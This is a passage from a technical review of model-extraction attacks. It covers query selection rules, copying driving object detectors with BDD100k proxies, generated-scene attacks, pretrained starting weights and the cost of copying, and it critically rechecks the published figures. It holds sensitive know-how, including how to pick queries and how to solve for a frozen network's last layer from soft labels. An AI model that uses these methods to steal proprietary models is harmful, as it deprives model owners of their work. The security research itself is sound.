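Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, in *Army of Thieves*, reran two of these rules with pretrained networks and the full ImageNet pool. The budget was 30,000, and again the victims returned only their top class. Random choice gave more accurate copies than either rule on three of the four tasks:

| Selection rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUBS200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
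| Random | 75.6% | 43.0% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
| Uncertainty | 74.2% | 40.6% | 54.1% | 29.4% |
| K-center | 74.2% | 42.3% | 58.8% | 34.6% |
| Disagreement among five networks | 82.9% | 47.9% | 64.8% | 33.3% |

One likely reason is the size of the pool. Thirty thousand queries covered almost a third of Pal and colleagues' pool but only about 2.5% of this one, so a rule that selects extremes could use all the queries on much stranger pictures. Jindal and colleagues similarly suggest that a single substitute may select noisy pictures that harm its training.

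Their remedy is to train five different networks on the same answers and send the pictures on which the networks disagree. If four networks label a picture "ship" and one labels it "truck", the vote shares are 0.8 and 0.2, giving an entropy of 0.50. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and five different labels give the maximum of 1.61. A second version averages the five networks' probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. When the budget runs out, the copier can also train on unsent pictures to which all five networks give the same label with high confidence.

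The last row of the table looks like a clear win on three tasks, but it changes two things at once. Five networks vote on each test picture, and combining networks usually raises accuracy whatever they learned from. The older rules used a single ResNet-34, and so, it seems, did random choice. The ResNet-34 in the group allows a fairer comparison:

| Victim | ResNet-34, random pictures | ResNet-34 in the group, best result |
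|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| Caltech256 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| CUBS200 | 33.8% | 36.3% |

Only the bird classifier shows a gain of more than a point, so most of the advantage seems to come from the extra networks. One of them, EfficientNet-B2, reached 87.6% on CIFAR-10 by itself, which is higher than the whole group's score. The paper doesn't report training the same five networks on random pictures, which would have settled the question.

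On birds, choosing by votes did slightly worse than random choice, even with all five networks voting. Five votes can split in only seven ways, so huge numbers of pictures get the same score, and with 200 species, many of them may get five different votes. Adding K-center to the version that averages probabilities raised accuracy to 45.9%, the best bird result in the study. That suggests choosing varied pictures matters more when there are many similar classes, though again there is no matching result for random pictures with five networks.

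### Very small budgets

The strongest evidence for selection comes from attacks with only a few thousand queries. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) passes the pool through three filters in each round. The first keeps the pictures with the highest entropy under the current substitute. The second groups these by how their entropy would change if the picture changed slightly and, for variety, keeps examples near the centre of each group. The third keeps the candidates that most resemble the earlier queries on which the substitute still disagrees most with the victim. Only the remaining pictures are sent to the victim, which again returns just its top class.

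Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random choice, K-center and three uncertainty rules. The table gives accuracy on the victim's task, and the last column shows the best-performing alternative to Marich.

| Victim | Public data | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Marich | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 90.8% | 74.0% | 52.6% |
| Digits, logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 90.8% | 81.1% | 77.9% |
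| Digits, small neural network | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 94.8% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet | 8,429 | 91.8% | 56.1% | 40.7% |
| BBC news topics, BERT | Other news articles | 1,070 | 98.7% | 87.0% | 76.4% |

Random choice is one of the rivals, so Marich beat it by at least 3 points in every row and by more than 15 in two. The accuracy plots average ten runs, so luck is less likely to explain the gains here than in the other studies. It makes sense that selection would help most when queries are scarce, since a large random sample would include the useful pictures anyway.

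Karmakar and Basu summarise the results as about 60% to 95% of the victim's accuracy for roughly 1,000 to 8,500 queries. The 95% figure is doubtful because it comes from a passage that gives the second copy in the paper's table an accuracy of 86.83%, which is the table's figure for the third copy. The range calculated from the table is 61% to 92%.

The methods Marich was compared with may also have been weak. On CIFAR-10, the best of them reached 40.7% accuracy with 8,429 ImageNet pictures, while Pal and colleagues reached 63.8% agreement with 10,000 randomly chosen pictures. Accuracy and agreement are different measures, and the networks differed, but the 23-point gap is large enough to suggest that better training would have helped these methods more than better selection. Marich's copy, at 56.1%, also scored below the one Pal and colleagues trained on random pictures.

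### How much to credit selection

Work outside model stealing gives further reason for caution. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that selection can do no better than random choice, or even worse, when the initial model is weak, when the batches are large, or when the data differ from those the model will later be used on. A copier with a proxy dataset typically has all three problems. Reported results for random sampling also vary by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, so the paper recommends repeating random baselines. Most of the gains over random choice in the ActiveThief experiments are smaller than this variation.

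The published attacks also can't simply be ranked by their scores, because their setups differ. When Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by what the attacker knows, the largest group contained at most 11. ActiveThief, Marich and Army of Thieves are more alike than most, since all three can work with unrelated public images and only the victim's top label, but they differ in victim models, network architectures, query budgets and the size of the image pool.

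*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the reported success of model stealing and the gains from active learning both mostly reflect the data the copier already had. The adaptive results in Knockoff Nets fit this view, because selection helped most when the pool included the private pictures. The clothing classifier is a partial exception, since selection raised agreement by almost 12 points even though its copier had only ImageNet.

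## BDD100k and driving data: copying object detectors

An image classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, but a driving system also has to know where things are. It uses an *object detector*, which returns a class, a box and usually a confidence score for each object it finds. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (Koda and Morikawa, 2024) describes a box by four numbers, two for the position of its centre and one each for its width and height. For a street photograph, a detector might return two cars and a pedestrian with confidences of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.71, so the copier gets three labelled objects from one query. But each label is closer to a hard label than a soft one, because the detector doesn't reveal how the other classes ranked.

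### When a detector returns nothing

The classifier of kitchens, bars, offices and garages had to divide a total probability of 1 among its classes, even when the picture showed a heron. A detector can return an empty list instead. It scores many candidate boxes separately, deletes those with low confidence, and then removes boxes that largely overlap a more confident one (*non-maximum suppression*). If no box in the heron picture scores high enough, the copier learns that the picture contains none of the victim's objects, but nothing about how the victim distinguishes trucks from buses.

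Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *MEAOD* that unrelated pictures can't be used to copy detectors as they can to copy classifiers. They blame non-maximum suppression, which seems wrong because that step only removes duplicates. In a 2024 follow-up from the same group, *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage*, Li, Pu and colleagues give a better reason, which is that detectors delete low-confidence boxes and so can return nothing for an unrelated picture. Neither paper measures how often this happens, and detectors probably return boxes for some unrelated pictures, since they make false detections and a random photograph may well have a car in it. Still, the argument explains why research on copying driving detectors uses BDD100k, with its dashboard views of American roads, instead of ImageNet.

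### Scoring a detector

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a box is in the right place. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to the left, the IoU is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. A detection normally counts as correct if the class is right and the IoU is at least 0.5.

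*Average precision* combines, for each class, precision (the share of returned boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector found). It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as boxes are added from the most to the least confident. Suppose the test pictures contain two traffic cones and the detector returns three boxes labelled "cone", of which the most and least confident are correct. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one cone and 2/3 when it has found both. Each cone accounts for half the recall, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83.

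*Mean average precision*, or mAP, is the mean of these figures over all classes. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, it is called mAP@50. A stricter version, mAP@50:95, averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Every class has the same weight, so traffic cones count for a tenth of a ten-class detector's score even if the test pictures contain a hundred times as many cars. If the copier's public pictures rarely show cones, the copied detector is likely to have a lower mAP.

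### Copying nuImages detectors with BDD100k

Li and colleagues trained some victim models on nuImages, a collection of street scenes from the self-driving company Motional, and others on COCO. The copier used pictures from BDD100k for the driving victims and from VOC, an older collection of photos of everyday objects, for the COCO victims. It ignored the human labels in both datasets.

Three of the four victim designs were versions of YOLO, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass. The fourth was Fast R-CNN, which *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) calls a two-stage detector because it classifies regions proposed by an earlier step. All the substitutes were YOLO models. The copier knew the victim's list of classes and could send it 10,000 pictures, 6,000 from the public dataset and 4,000 from the web.

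The method has three parts. The first chooses public pictures that leave the current substitute in doubt, as several attacks on classifiers do, but it measures doubt about both class and position. For each object that the substitute detects:

class doubt = objectness × (1 − (p₁ − p₂))²

position doubt = Σ (1 − IoU(b₀, bⱼ))

Objectness is the substitute's confidence that the box contains an object, p₁ and p₂ are its two highest class probabilities, b₀ is its most confident box for the object, and the bⱼ are its other boxes for the same object. For example, if the objectness is 0.8 and the probabilities are 0.5 for car and 0.4 for truck, the class doubt is 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65. If two other boxes overlap the best one with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.6, the position doubt is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The object's score is the product of the two doubts, about 0.32, and the picture's score is the sum of its objects'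 scores, which favours crowded streets. An object the substitute doesn't detect adds nothing to the score, so this rule is poor at finding classes the substitute hasn't yet learned.

The second part tries to fill that gap. The copier counts the victim's labels so far, identifies the rare classes, and searches the web for pictures of them. Many results are irrelevant, so the substitute scores each one:

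S = α × mean confidence + (standard deviation of confidence) × picture size

The first term, weighted by α, favours pictures that resemble those in the victim's task. The second favours large pictures in which some objects stand out from the background.

The third part corrects the victim's answers. Missed objects do more damage in detection than in classification, because a detector is trained to treat everything outside the labelled boxes as background. If the victim misses a cone, the substitute learns that cones are background. The copier therefore runs the substitute on the same picture at several sizes and adds any box that reappears in nearly the same place each time. To remove false detections, the copier also discards boxes below a confidence threshold, which is higher for classes with many detections. Some of the training labels therefore come from the substitute rather than the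 victim. This could raise accuracy while lowering agreement with the victim, but Li and colleagues report only accuracy against human labels.

The table gives mAP@50, with each copy's share of the victim's score in brackets.

| Victim → substitute | nuImages: victim | Random BDD100k | Full method | COCO: victim | Random VOC | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 → YOLOv5 | 0.719 | 0.505 (70.2%) | 0.579 (80.5%) | 0.641 | 0.399 (62.2%) | 0.457 (71.3%) |
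| YOLOv7 → YOLOv7 | 0.794 | 0.439 (55.3%) | 0.554 (69.8%) | 0.697 | 0.382 (54.8%) | 0.455 (65.3%) |
| YOLOv7 → YOLOv5 | 0.794 | 0.486 (61.2%) | 0.576 (72.5%) | 0.697 | 0.388 (55.7%) | 0.454 (65.1%) |
| YOLOv3 → YOLOv5 | 0.742 | 0.481 (64.8%) | 0.552 (74.4%) | 0.653 | 0.377 (57.7%) | 0.424 (64.9%) |
| Fast R-CNN → YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.412 (67.0%) | 0.523 (85.0%) | 0.554 | 0.400 (72.2%) | 0.447 (80.7%) |
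| YOLOv5 → YOLOv7 | 0.719 | 0.439 (61.1%) | 0.543 (75.5%) | 0.641 | 0.401 (62.6%) | 0.435 (67.9%) |

Li and colleagues say they extracted over 70% of the victim's performance, but 5 of the 12 copies fall short of that. The driving copies did better than the COCO copies in every row.

Using a different design from the victim's reduced the copy's score only slightly, if at all. A YOLOv5 copy of the YOLOv7 driving victim even beat a YOLOv7 copy, 0.576 to 0.554. The 85.0% for Fast R-CNN is high because the victim is weak, and that copy has the lowest score of all the driving copies. The YOLOv5 copies of the four driving victims all score between 0.523 and 0.579, while the victims range from 0.615 to 0.794. Better victims hardly produced better copies, which suggests that the query images were the main limit. Li and colleagues also conclude that the query data matters more than knowing the victim's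 design.

### What each part contributed

Li and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, using YOLOv5 for both victim and substitute and the same budget.

| Parts in use | nuImages | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None (random pictures) | 0.505 (70.2%) | 0.399 (62.2%) |
| Selection | 0.529 (73.6%) | 0.428 (66.8%) |
| Web pictures | 0.495 (68.8%) | 0.396 (61.8%) |
| Selection and web pictures | 0.574 (79.8%) | 0.428 (66.8%) |
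| Selection and label correction | 0.552 (76.8%) | 0.430 (67.1%) |
| All three | 0.579 (80.5%) | 0.457 (71.3%) |

The paper lists selection with label correction as reaching 80.5% of the victim's score on nuImages, but dividing the copy's score of 0.552 by the victim's 0.719 gives 76.8%. This was the best result without web pictures, so BDD100k alone gave at most 76.8% of the victim's score, and the copier needed pictures from elsewhere to reach 80.5%.

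The effect of the web pictures is harder to assess. Adding them to random BDD100k pictures lowered the score slightly, although Li and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that web pictures help. Adding them after selection raised the nuImages score by 0.045 but left the COCO score unchanged unless the copier also corrected the labels. They may have helped more after selection because a substitute trained on well-chosen pictures filters web results better. Each setting has only one score, so chance could also explain some of the smaller differences.

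It is also unclear whether measuring uncertainty about object position helps. Li and colleagues adapted CloudLeak, an earlier attack on classifiers, for comparison. It scored 0.551 on the YOLOv5 driving victim, while their own selection rule alone scored 0.529. On COCO, their rule scored higher, at 0.428 compared with 0.391 for CloudLeak.

### How much of the gap comes from the proxy?

The driving victim models were trained on 60,655 images and the copies on only 10,000, so a copy could perform worse than its victim even if its images came from nuImages. Li and colleagues don't report a copy trained on nuImages images, which would separate the effect of having fewer images from the effect of using a different dataset.

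Koda and Morikawa made this kind of comparison while testing a defence. They split each of three datasets between the victim and the copier, then trained networks on the copier's share, once with human labels and once with the victim's outputs as labels. The scores are mAP@50, and those in the last two columns are averaged over 30 networks.

| Dataset | Victim's pictures | Copier's pictures | Victim | Human labels | Victim's answers |
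|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 (everyday objects) | 2,501 | 2,259 | 70.8% | 71.4% | 67.4% |
| Traffic signs and lights | 3,298 | 692 | 96.6% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| CityPersons (people in streets) | 2,276 | 450 | 37.4% | 30.5% | 31.6% |

On the two street datasets, the victim's answers were as good for training as human labels. The copies fell about 15% short of their victims, but so did the networks trained on human labels. The likely cause is the small number of images, though the copier's network was also smaller. So part of the gap in the nuImages experiment probably comes from the query budget rather than from BDD100k.

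A larger query budget didn't close that gap. When Li and colleagues raised the number of queries from 5,000 to 25,000, the copies improved and then levelled off at no more than about 86% of the victim's score. They link the plateau to the copier having used a larger share of the available pictures. But in the driving experiment, 25,000 is only about a quarter of the 93,690 pictures the copier had collected. It seems more likely that the remaining pictures were too similar to those already sent, or lacked something found in nuImages.

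CityPersons also provides a counterexample to the claim that the substitute's design matters little. When Koda and Morikawa used Faster R-CNN, a successor to Fast R-CNN, as the substitute, the copy reached only 11.7%, even after they doubled the training time, and they treat the attack as a failure. The attack used just 450 pictures, so it is weak evidence of how the same design would do with 10,000.

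Copying saved computing time. On two graphics cards, the victim driving models took between 81 and 127 hours to train, while the copies took about 27 or 28. These figures leave out query fees. The copier also had to gather more pictures than the victim's owner had used.

### Classes that don't line up

nuImages originally has 23 classes. Li and colleagues merged similar ones to get ten, following nuScenes, a related dataset from the same company. The nuScenes detection task covers cars, trucks, buses, trailers, construction vehicles, pedestrians, motorcycles, bicycles, traffic cones and barriers. BDD100k has labels for six of these, so the label overlap is 60%.

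The missing labels matter less than this figure suggests, because the victim can detect cones in a BDD100k picture of roadworks whether or not BDD100k labels them. The random BDD100k copy of YOLOv5 seems to have benefited from this. If it had learned only the six shared classes, it would have needed an average precision of 0.84 on them to reach its overall score of 0.505, which is implausibly high for a copy whose victim averaged 0.719. Label overlap also predicted little in the COCO experiment. Li and colleagues kept only the 20 COCO classes that also occur in VOC, making the overlap 100%, yet those copies did worse than the driving ones.

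Proxy pictures work less well when the objects the victim detects are rare or absent in them. Li and colleagues expect a copier's driving pictures to consist mainly of pedestrians and vehicles, with few cones or signs, so they add web pictures. Koda and Morikawa used a small version of COCO to query their VOC victim, but not their traffic-sign and CityPersons victims, because COCO's classes don't fully cover theirs. This is a serious obstacle for traffic signs, since COCO has few pictures of particular speed limits, but it might not be for CityPersons, which divides people into pedestrians, riders, sitting persons, other persons and groups. COCO has a single class for people, but its photographs include people sitting and riding, and the victim would label them with its own classes.

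Merging classes limits what anyone can steal. nuImages distinguishes adults, children, construction workers and police officers, but its ten-class version labels them all as pedestrians. If the victim model returns only "pedestrian", the copier can't learn from its outputs which pedestrians are children. Merging also makes copying easier by a measure that weights all classes equally, because it removes rare classes.

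Someone copying a detector might not want every class. Li and colleagues ranked the nuImages classes by frequency and got better scores by copying only the most common ones than by copying all ten. They recommend this to improve the copy and reduce the cost. However, the mean score can rise without the copy improving. If a copy scores 0.7 on cars and 0.3 on cones, its mean is 0.5, and dropping cones raises the mean to 0.7 even if the copy detects cars no better.

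### Generating scenes instead of collecting them

Two other attacks make their own pictures of the objects the victim detects. The first, *Imitated Detectors* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), starts from a few real pictures, generates objects from text descriptions and assembles them into new images. Li and colleagues argue that the generated objects can be poor and that the images lack backgrounds, which they expect to limit the method on real-world scenes.

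*SODM* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) generates whole scenes and doesn't require the copier to know the victim's classes. The copier first sends the victim assorted pictures from the internet and notes every class it returns with a confidence above 0.8. ChatGPT then writes scene descriptions for those classes, and Stable Diffusion turns them into pictures. To get more information from the victim, the copier also makes altered versions of the pictures, either by blanking out random patches or by adding small changes designed to mislead a detector.

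Their victim model recognised VOC's 20 everyday classes. The table compares the two attacks with one that used public photographs, as Knockoff Nets does. The percentages again give the copy's score as a share of the victim's.

| Pictures sent | Queries | mAP@50 | Stricter mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public photographs | 35,780 | 0.207 (27%) | 0.073 (14%) |
| Some real pictures, plus generated objects | 12,000 | 0.612 (80%) | 0.376 (70%) |
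| Generated scenes | 8,993 | 0.716 (93%) | 0.429 (80%) |
| Generated scenes, filtered | 8,390 | 0.689 (90%) | 0.416 (77%) |

The first row comes closest to testing whether unrelated pictures fail against detectors. With ImageNet or OpenImages, the same approach kept at least 81% of the victim's accuracy when copying classifiers. The detector copy kept 27%, and only 5% when a box needed an IoU of 0.75, so it found some objects but placed the boxes badly. Zhang and colleagues don't name the public dataset or report how many of its pictures produced an empty answer, so empty answers are a plausible explanation for the failure but not an established one.

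The query count for the generated scenes is also doubtful. The 8,993 pictures are supposed to combine two sets of altered pictures, but the paper lists 9,460 pictures in one set and 9,155 in the other, and a combined set can't be smaller than either part. The main result doesn't depend on this combination, since 9,633 unaltered generated pictures gave 0.705, or 92% of the victim's score.

The 93% and 80.5% results don't establish that generated scenes work better than BDD100k, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test a driving detector. VOC consists of familiar things such as dogs, sofas and bicycles, which an image generator can draw from a short description. A street scene may contain a dozen small, partly hidden objects, and a detector also has to handle their number and arrangement. *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* (2023) describes a third method,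 which trains a generator specifically for the attack and extends that approach to predicting boxes.

### From research models to real cars

In all these experiments, researchers trained the victim models themselves on public datasets. The conclusions about commercial detectors are therefore extrapolations, including Li and colleagues' claim that their work reveals a weakness in cloud services. The 2024 follow-up used nuImages and BDD100k again, but it tested a defence and reports the copies' scores only at the point when the defence detected the copying. The copies of driving models then scored about 12% as high as their victims, which doesn't show how good a finished copy would be.

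In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues judged work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it. There is less evidence on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. BDD100k should be a convenient proxy there, because a segmentation model normally labels the whole picture and so can't return an empty list as an object detector can. *Segmentations-Leak* (2019) notes that BDD100k uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes, while another driving dataset, Mapillary Vistas, has 65. But that study tried to determine whether particular pictures were in a model's training data, not to copy the model.

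Unlike a cloud service, a driving detector usually runs on the car's own computer, so a thief may have physical access to it and no need to pay for queries. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of security threats, lists querying as one way to steal a model, alongside reverse engineering, unauthorised access to the model's files, and side channels, which are traces such as timing that reveal what a computer is doing. A thief who obtained the files would have the original model and would need neither BDD100k nor a substitute.

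## What the pretrained starting network contributes

Many of the copied photograph classifiers began as networks that could already recognise a thousand kinds of object. In Orekondy and colleagues' experiments and Atli and colleagues' reproduction, both the victims and the substitutes started from weights trained on ImageNet, which was also the proxy dataset. A substitute's accuracy could therefore come from the victim's outputs, the proxy images, or what the starting network had already learned. Comparing the substitute's accuracy with the victim's doesn't show how much each contributed.

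The copier doesn't use ImageNet's human labels when it queries the target model with ImageNet pictures, but the starting network was trained on those labels, so the copier still gets much of their benefit through the weights. The starting network was also trained on the query pictures. This overlap probably matters little, because OpenImages wasn't used in pretraining, and copies made with it still had relative accuracy within 0.04 of those made with ImageNet. But both sets of copies started from the same weights, so this comparison doesn't measure what the weights contributed.

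A pretrained network also can't copy the victim on its own. Its features may separate sparrows from gulls, but they don't show which of the victim's 200 outputs stands for which species, so without any labels it would score about 0.5% on the birds. Because the copy needs both the features and the victim's answers, its accuracy can't be divided into a share from each. An experiment can only measure how much accuracy falls when the copier lacks one of them.

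### Comparisons that would separate the sources

| Starting weights | Pictures | Labels from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Public | Victim | The usual attack |
| Random | Public | Victim | How far the attack depends on pretraining |
| Pretrained | A few from the task | People | What the copier could build without the victim |
| Pretrained | The same few | Victim | Whether the victim's answers beat human labels |

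A copy can succeed when training starts from random weights. Kariyappa and colleagues trained their substitutes this way, and one reached 92% of a traffic-sign victim's accuracy using CIFAR-10 pictures. Asano and Saeed's student also started from random weights and nearly matched its teacher on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, though it used far more queries than most copiers could make. Neither result shows that 60,000 queries would be enough for 200 bird species. Pretraining does seem to make a poor proxy less harmful to the copy, as the CINIC-10 results in *Attackers Can Do Better* suggested.

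Atli and colleagues tried the reverse, with pretrained substitutes and victims trained from scratch. Their copies were much poorer, so a pretrained substitute is not enough by itself, and a victim may be easier to copy if it started from similar weights. But those victims also had far fewer layers, were trained with a different algorithm and apparently took 32-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones. A cleaner test would train the same ResNet-34 victim twice, once from ImageNet weights and once from random ones.

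### The same pictures, labelled with and without the victim

Shafran and colleagues made the comparison in the last two rows of the table in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. They trained substitutes on between 1% and 100% of the victim's own training pictures, using the original human labels, the victim's soft labels or its hard labels. For the object, bird and room classifiers, every substitute started as an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34.

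The three kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy. The same was true on CIFAR-10, and the victim's answers didn't make training faster there either, although soft labels helped somewhat when the copier had very few pictures. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim serves merely as a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that people could also have provided.

The results from Orekondy and colleagues are less uniform: with the private pictures, the victim's soft labels did 6.2 points worse than human labels on birds and 3.8 points better on objects. Those runs had different training schedules, so they are a weaker test of the labels. Neither study is evidence that a victim's answers are generally much better than human labels for pictures from its own task.

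The finding that people can replace the victim as the source of labels applies only to a copier who already has pictures from the task. Most ImageNet pictures show things other than birds, such as sofas, and a person could not sensibly assign those to a bird species. For these proxy pictures, the bird classifier is the only possible source of labels.

### How much the copier's own data explains

Shafran and colleagues argue that an attack's success depends mostly on how much of the private data the copier already has. To test this on CIFAR-10, they fixed the number of queries at the size of the victim's training set. The copier had some share of the private images and used noise, images of house numbers or CIFAR-100 images for the remaining queries.

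Using only private pictures, a copier reached 79.2% accuracy with a tenth of the training set and 92.1% with half, compared with 95.5% for the victim. Extra queries raised accuracy by up to 50% for a copier with 1% of the private data, but by at most 1.4% for one with half. With 1% of the private data, accuracy was 47.2% when the query budget was filled with noise and 75.3% when it was filled with pictures of house numbers.

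These results show that private pictures are useful to a copier, but not that they are necessary. Truong and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 victim this study reused, reached 93.5% with 50,000 CIFAR-100 pictures and no private ones, which is better than this study's result with half the private data. Shafran and colleagues would attribute this to the similarity between the two datasets. That is reasonable, but it means "prior knowledge" includes knowing which free public dataset to use.

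A repeat of the experiment on objects, birds and rooms filled the query budget with ImageNet pictures. When the copier had little private data, the ImageNet queries helped considerably, especially on objects and rooms, but the gain shrank as its share of the private data grew. The copier started from the same pretrained network with or without the extra queries, so pretraining can't explain the gain, which must come from the public pictures and the victim's answers to them.

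### Why the public queries help at all

Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that divides a plane with one straight line. A copier who measures the line's slope in one place knows it everywhere, including in the region the owner cares about. If the owner adds unrelated bends outside that region, the copier has to estimate five or nine numbers instead of one, and measurements taken outside the region no longer reveal the slope inside it.

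They then altered real victim models in a similar way, so that each returned a plausible but false answer whenever the original model's confidence fell below a threshold. Public queries became much less useful, and in some cases the copy did worse than one trained on the private pictures alone.

The results at stricter settings are weak evidence, because those settings also damaged the victim. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 90%, the filter gave false answers to 15.9% of genuine test pictures and lowered the victim's accuracy from 95.5% to 84.1%. At 99%, nearly every genuine picture got a false answer and accuracy was 2.3%, so the copy's failure is unsurprising. Shafran and colleagues present the filter as a way to measure what public queries reveal, not as a defence. An ordinary victim has no such filter, and it also applies the features it learned from birds to pictures of sofas.

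Their estimate of how rarely a blind query is useful is less reliable. They report that the victim classified 0.00001% of random CIFAR-10 queries with high confidence, but they had softened its probabilities with a temperature of 2. At the normal temperature, the same test gives 59%.

### When copying saves money

If an owner needs n pictures, each costing c to collect and p to label, and a copier needs m pictures at c′ and p′, copying is cheaper when

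m(p′ + c′) < n(p + c)

For CIFAR-10, Shafran and colleagues treat collecting the pictures as practically free and put the cost of labelling all 60,000 at $2,000 with Google or $2,400 with Amazon. At Amazon's price, a copier who needs only 3,000 private pictures saves money if the victim charges less than $0.80 per answer. One who generates 20 million artificial queries breaks even at $0.00012 per answer.

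They conclude that copying is often no cheaper than training a model honestly, but their own formula suggests that it is cheaper with proxy datasets. Amazon's labelling price works out at $0.04 per picture, while the Google prediction service in Tramèr and colleagues' 2016 study charged as little as $0.0005 per query. At those prices, 60,000 answers would cost $30. Human labels for the 6,000 private bird photographs would cost $240, and probably more, since few people can tell 200 species apart. The copier needs ten times as many pictures as the owner but still pays an eighth as much. The prices are eight years apart, but copying would remain cheaper unless the victim charged more than $0.004 per answer.

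The formula leaves out computing costs and treats a worse copy as equal to the original. The formula also weakens the paper's emphasis on scarce private data, because a copier who can collect suitable pictures for free doesn't need the owner's. Shafran and colleagues say a copier can't save on both data and queries if public pictures reveal little about the private task. For ordinary victims, such pictures often reveal a lot, as the CIFAR-100 result shows. The paper also names medical data as a case where expensive labels could make copying worthwhile, although ImageNet worked worst on retina scans.

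### Victims and copies built on foundation models

*Foundation models* are large networks pretrained on broad data, which others adapt to their own tasks. Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested whether a classifier built from one is easier to copy. The victim classifiers recognised CIFAR-10's classes, indoor scenes or the objects in Caltech256. Some were ResNets pretrained on the usual 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, and others were vision transformers (ViTs), a newer kind of image network, pretrained on all 14 million.

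The copier sent the victim 5,000 random ImageNet pictures, received only the top class for each, and kept 500 of them to check progress. In the main experiment, the substitute was always ViT-L/16, the largest of the transformers, with only its last layer trained. The table shows the smallest ResNet victim and the largest transformer victim. Both also had only their last layers trained.

| Task | Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Relative accuracy | Agreement |
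|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 80.7% | 83.0% | 1.03 | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 97.6% | 94.5% | 0.97 | 94.3% |
| Rooms | ResNet-18 | 54.7% | 36.9% | 0.67 | 40.2% |
| Rooms | ViT-L/16 | 87.4% | 59.0% | 0.68 | 60.5% |
| Objects | ResNet-18 | 67.8% | 47.4% | 0.70 | 46.2% |
| Objects | ViT-L/16 | 94.1% | 62.8% | 0.67 | 62.9% |

Raj and Varma conclude from the agreement figures that victims built on foundation models are easier to steal. Relative accuracy doesn't show this, since it is about the same for both victims on rooms and slightly lower for the transformer on the other two tasks. Agreement with a weak victim is likely to be low even when the copier gets a useful model, because a copy with better features may not repeat the victim's many mistakes.

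The results for victims with all their layers trained support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, training all the layers raised the ResNet-18 victim's accuracy to 96.5% and the copy's agreement with it to 90.9%. Agreement then ranged from 90.9% to 94.0% with the four ResNets, and was 91.1% and 94.0% with the two transformers tested. On rooms, agreement was still higher with the transformers, at 54% to 56% compared with 41% to 49% with the ResNets.

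The experiments are better evidence of what the copier's starting network contributes. A copy of a ResNet-34 victim reached 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 82.0%. Training can smooth out some of a victim's errors, but a seven-point improvement from top-class answers to a few thousand ImageNet pictures suggests that much of the copy's ability was already in the starting network. The choice of substitute matters for the same reason. When the victim was a ViT-B/16 transformer trained to classify rooms, a ResNet-34 substitute agreed with it 25.4% of the time, and a ViT-L/16 substitute agreed 46.8% of the time.

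### When only the last layer is secret

Raj and Varma offer an explanation based on the frozen layers. Plots of the transformers' internal features show that CIFAR-10's classes form well-separated clusters before any training on CIFAR-10. Because this leaves little for the last layer to do, a copier who starts with an equally good network does not need to learn much from the model being copied.

Some algebra shows how far this could go. Let f(x) be the frozen network's features for picture x. The last layer gives class k the raw score wₖ · f(x) + bₖ, so the ratio of two returned probabilities satisfies

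ln(pₖ / p₁) = (wₖ − w₁) · f(x) + (bₖ − b₁)

If the copier has the same frozen network, f(x) is known and the equation is linear. ViT-L/16 has 1,024 features, so there are 1,025 unknowns for each class after the first, and every soft label gives one equation for each of those classes. In principle, exact probabilities for 1,025 sufficiently varied pictures would be enough to solve for the whole last layer, whatever the pictures show. Tramèr and colleagues used the same method on logistic regressions, whereas here it applies to the last layer of a much larger network.

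Raj and Varma's victim models returned only top classes, which give inequalities instead of equations, so the copies remained approximate. Using the same frozen network as the victim did not guarantee a close copy either. A ResNet-18 copy of the ResNet-18 object classifier agreed with it on only 25.3% of test pictures, while the ViT-L/16 copy agreed on 46.2%. Better features helped more than matching ones, at least in this case.

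Owners therefore can't rely on a weaker network for protection. On CIFAR-10, an owner who picked the ResNet-18 in the table over ViT-L/16 would lose 17 points of accuracy, and the copier's model would still be better than the owner's. Raj and Varma, by contrast, describe a choice between accuracy and privacy.

### How often papers leave the starting weights out

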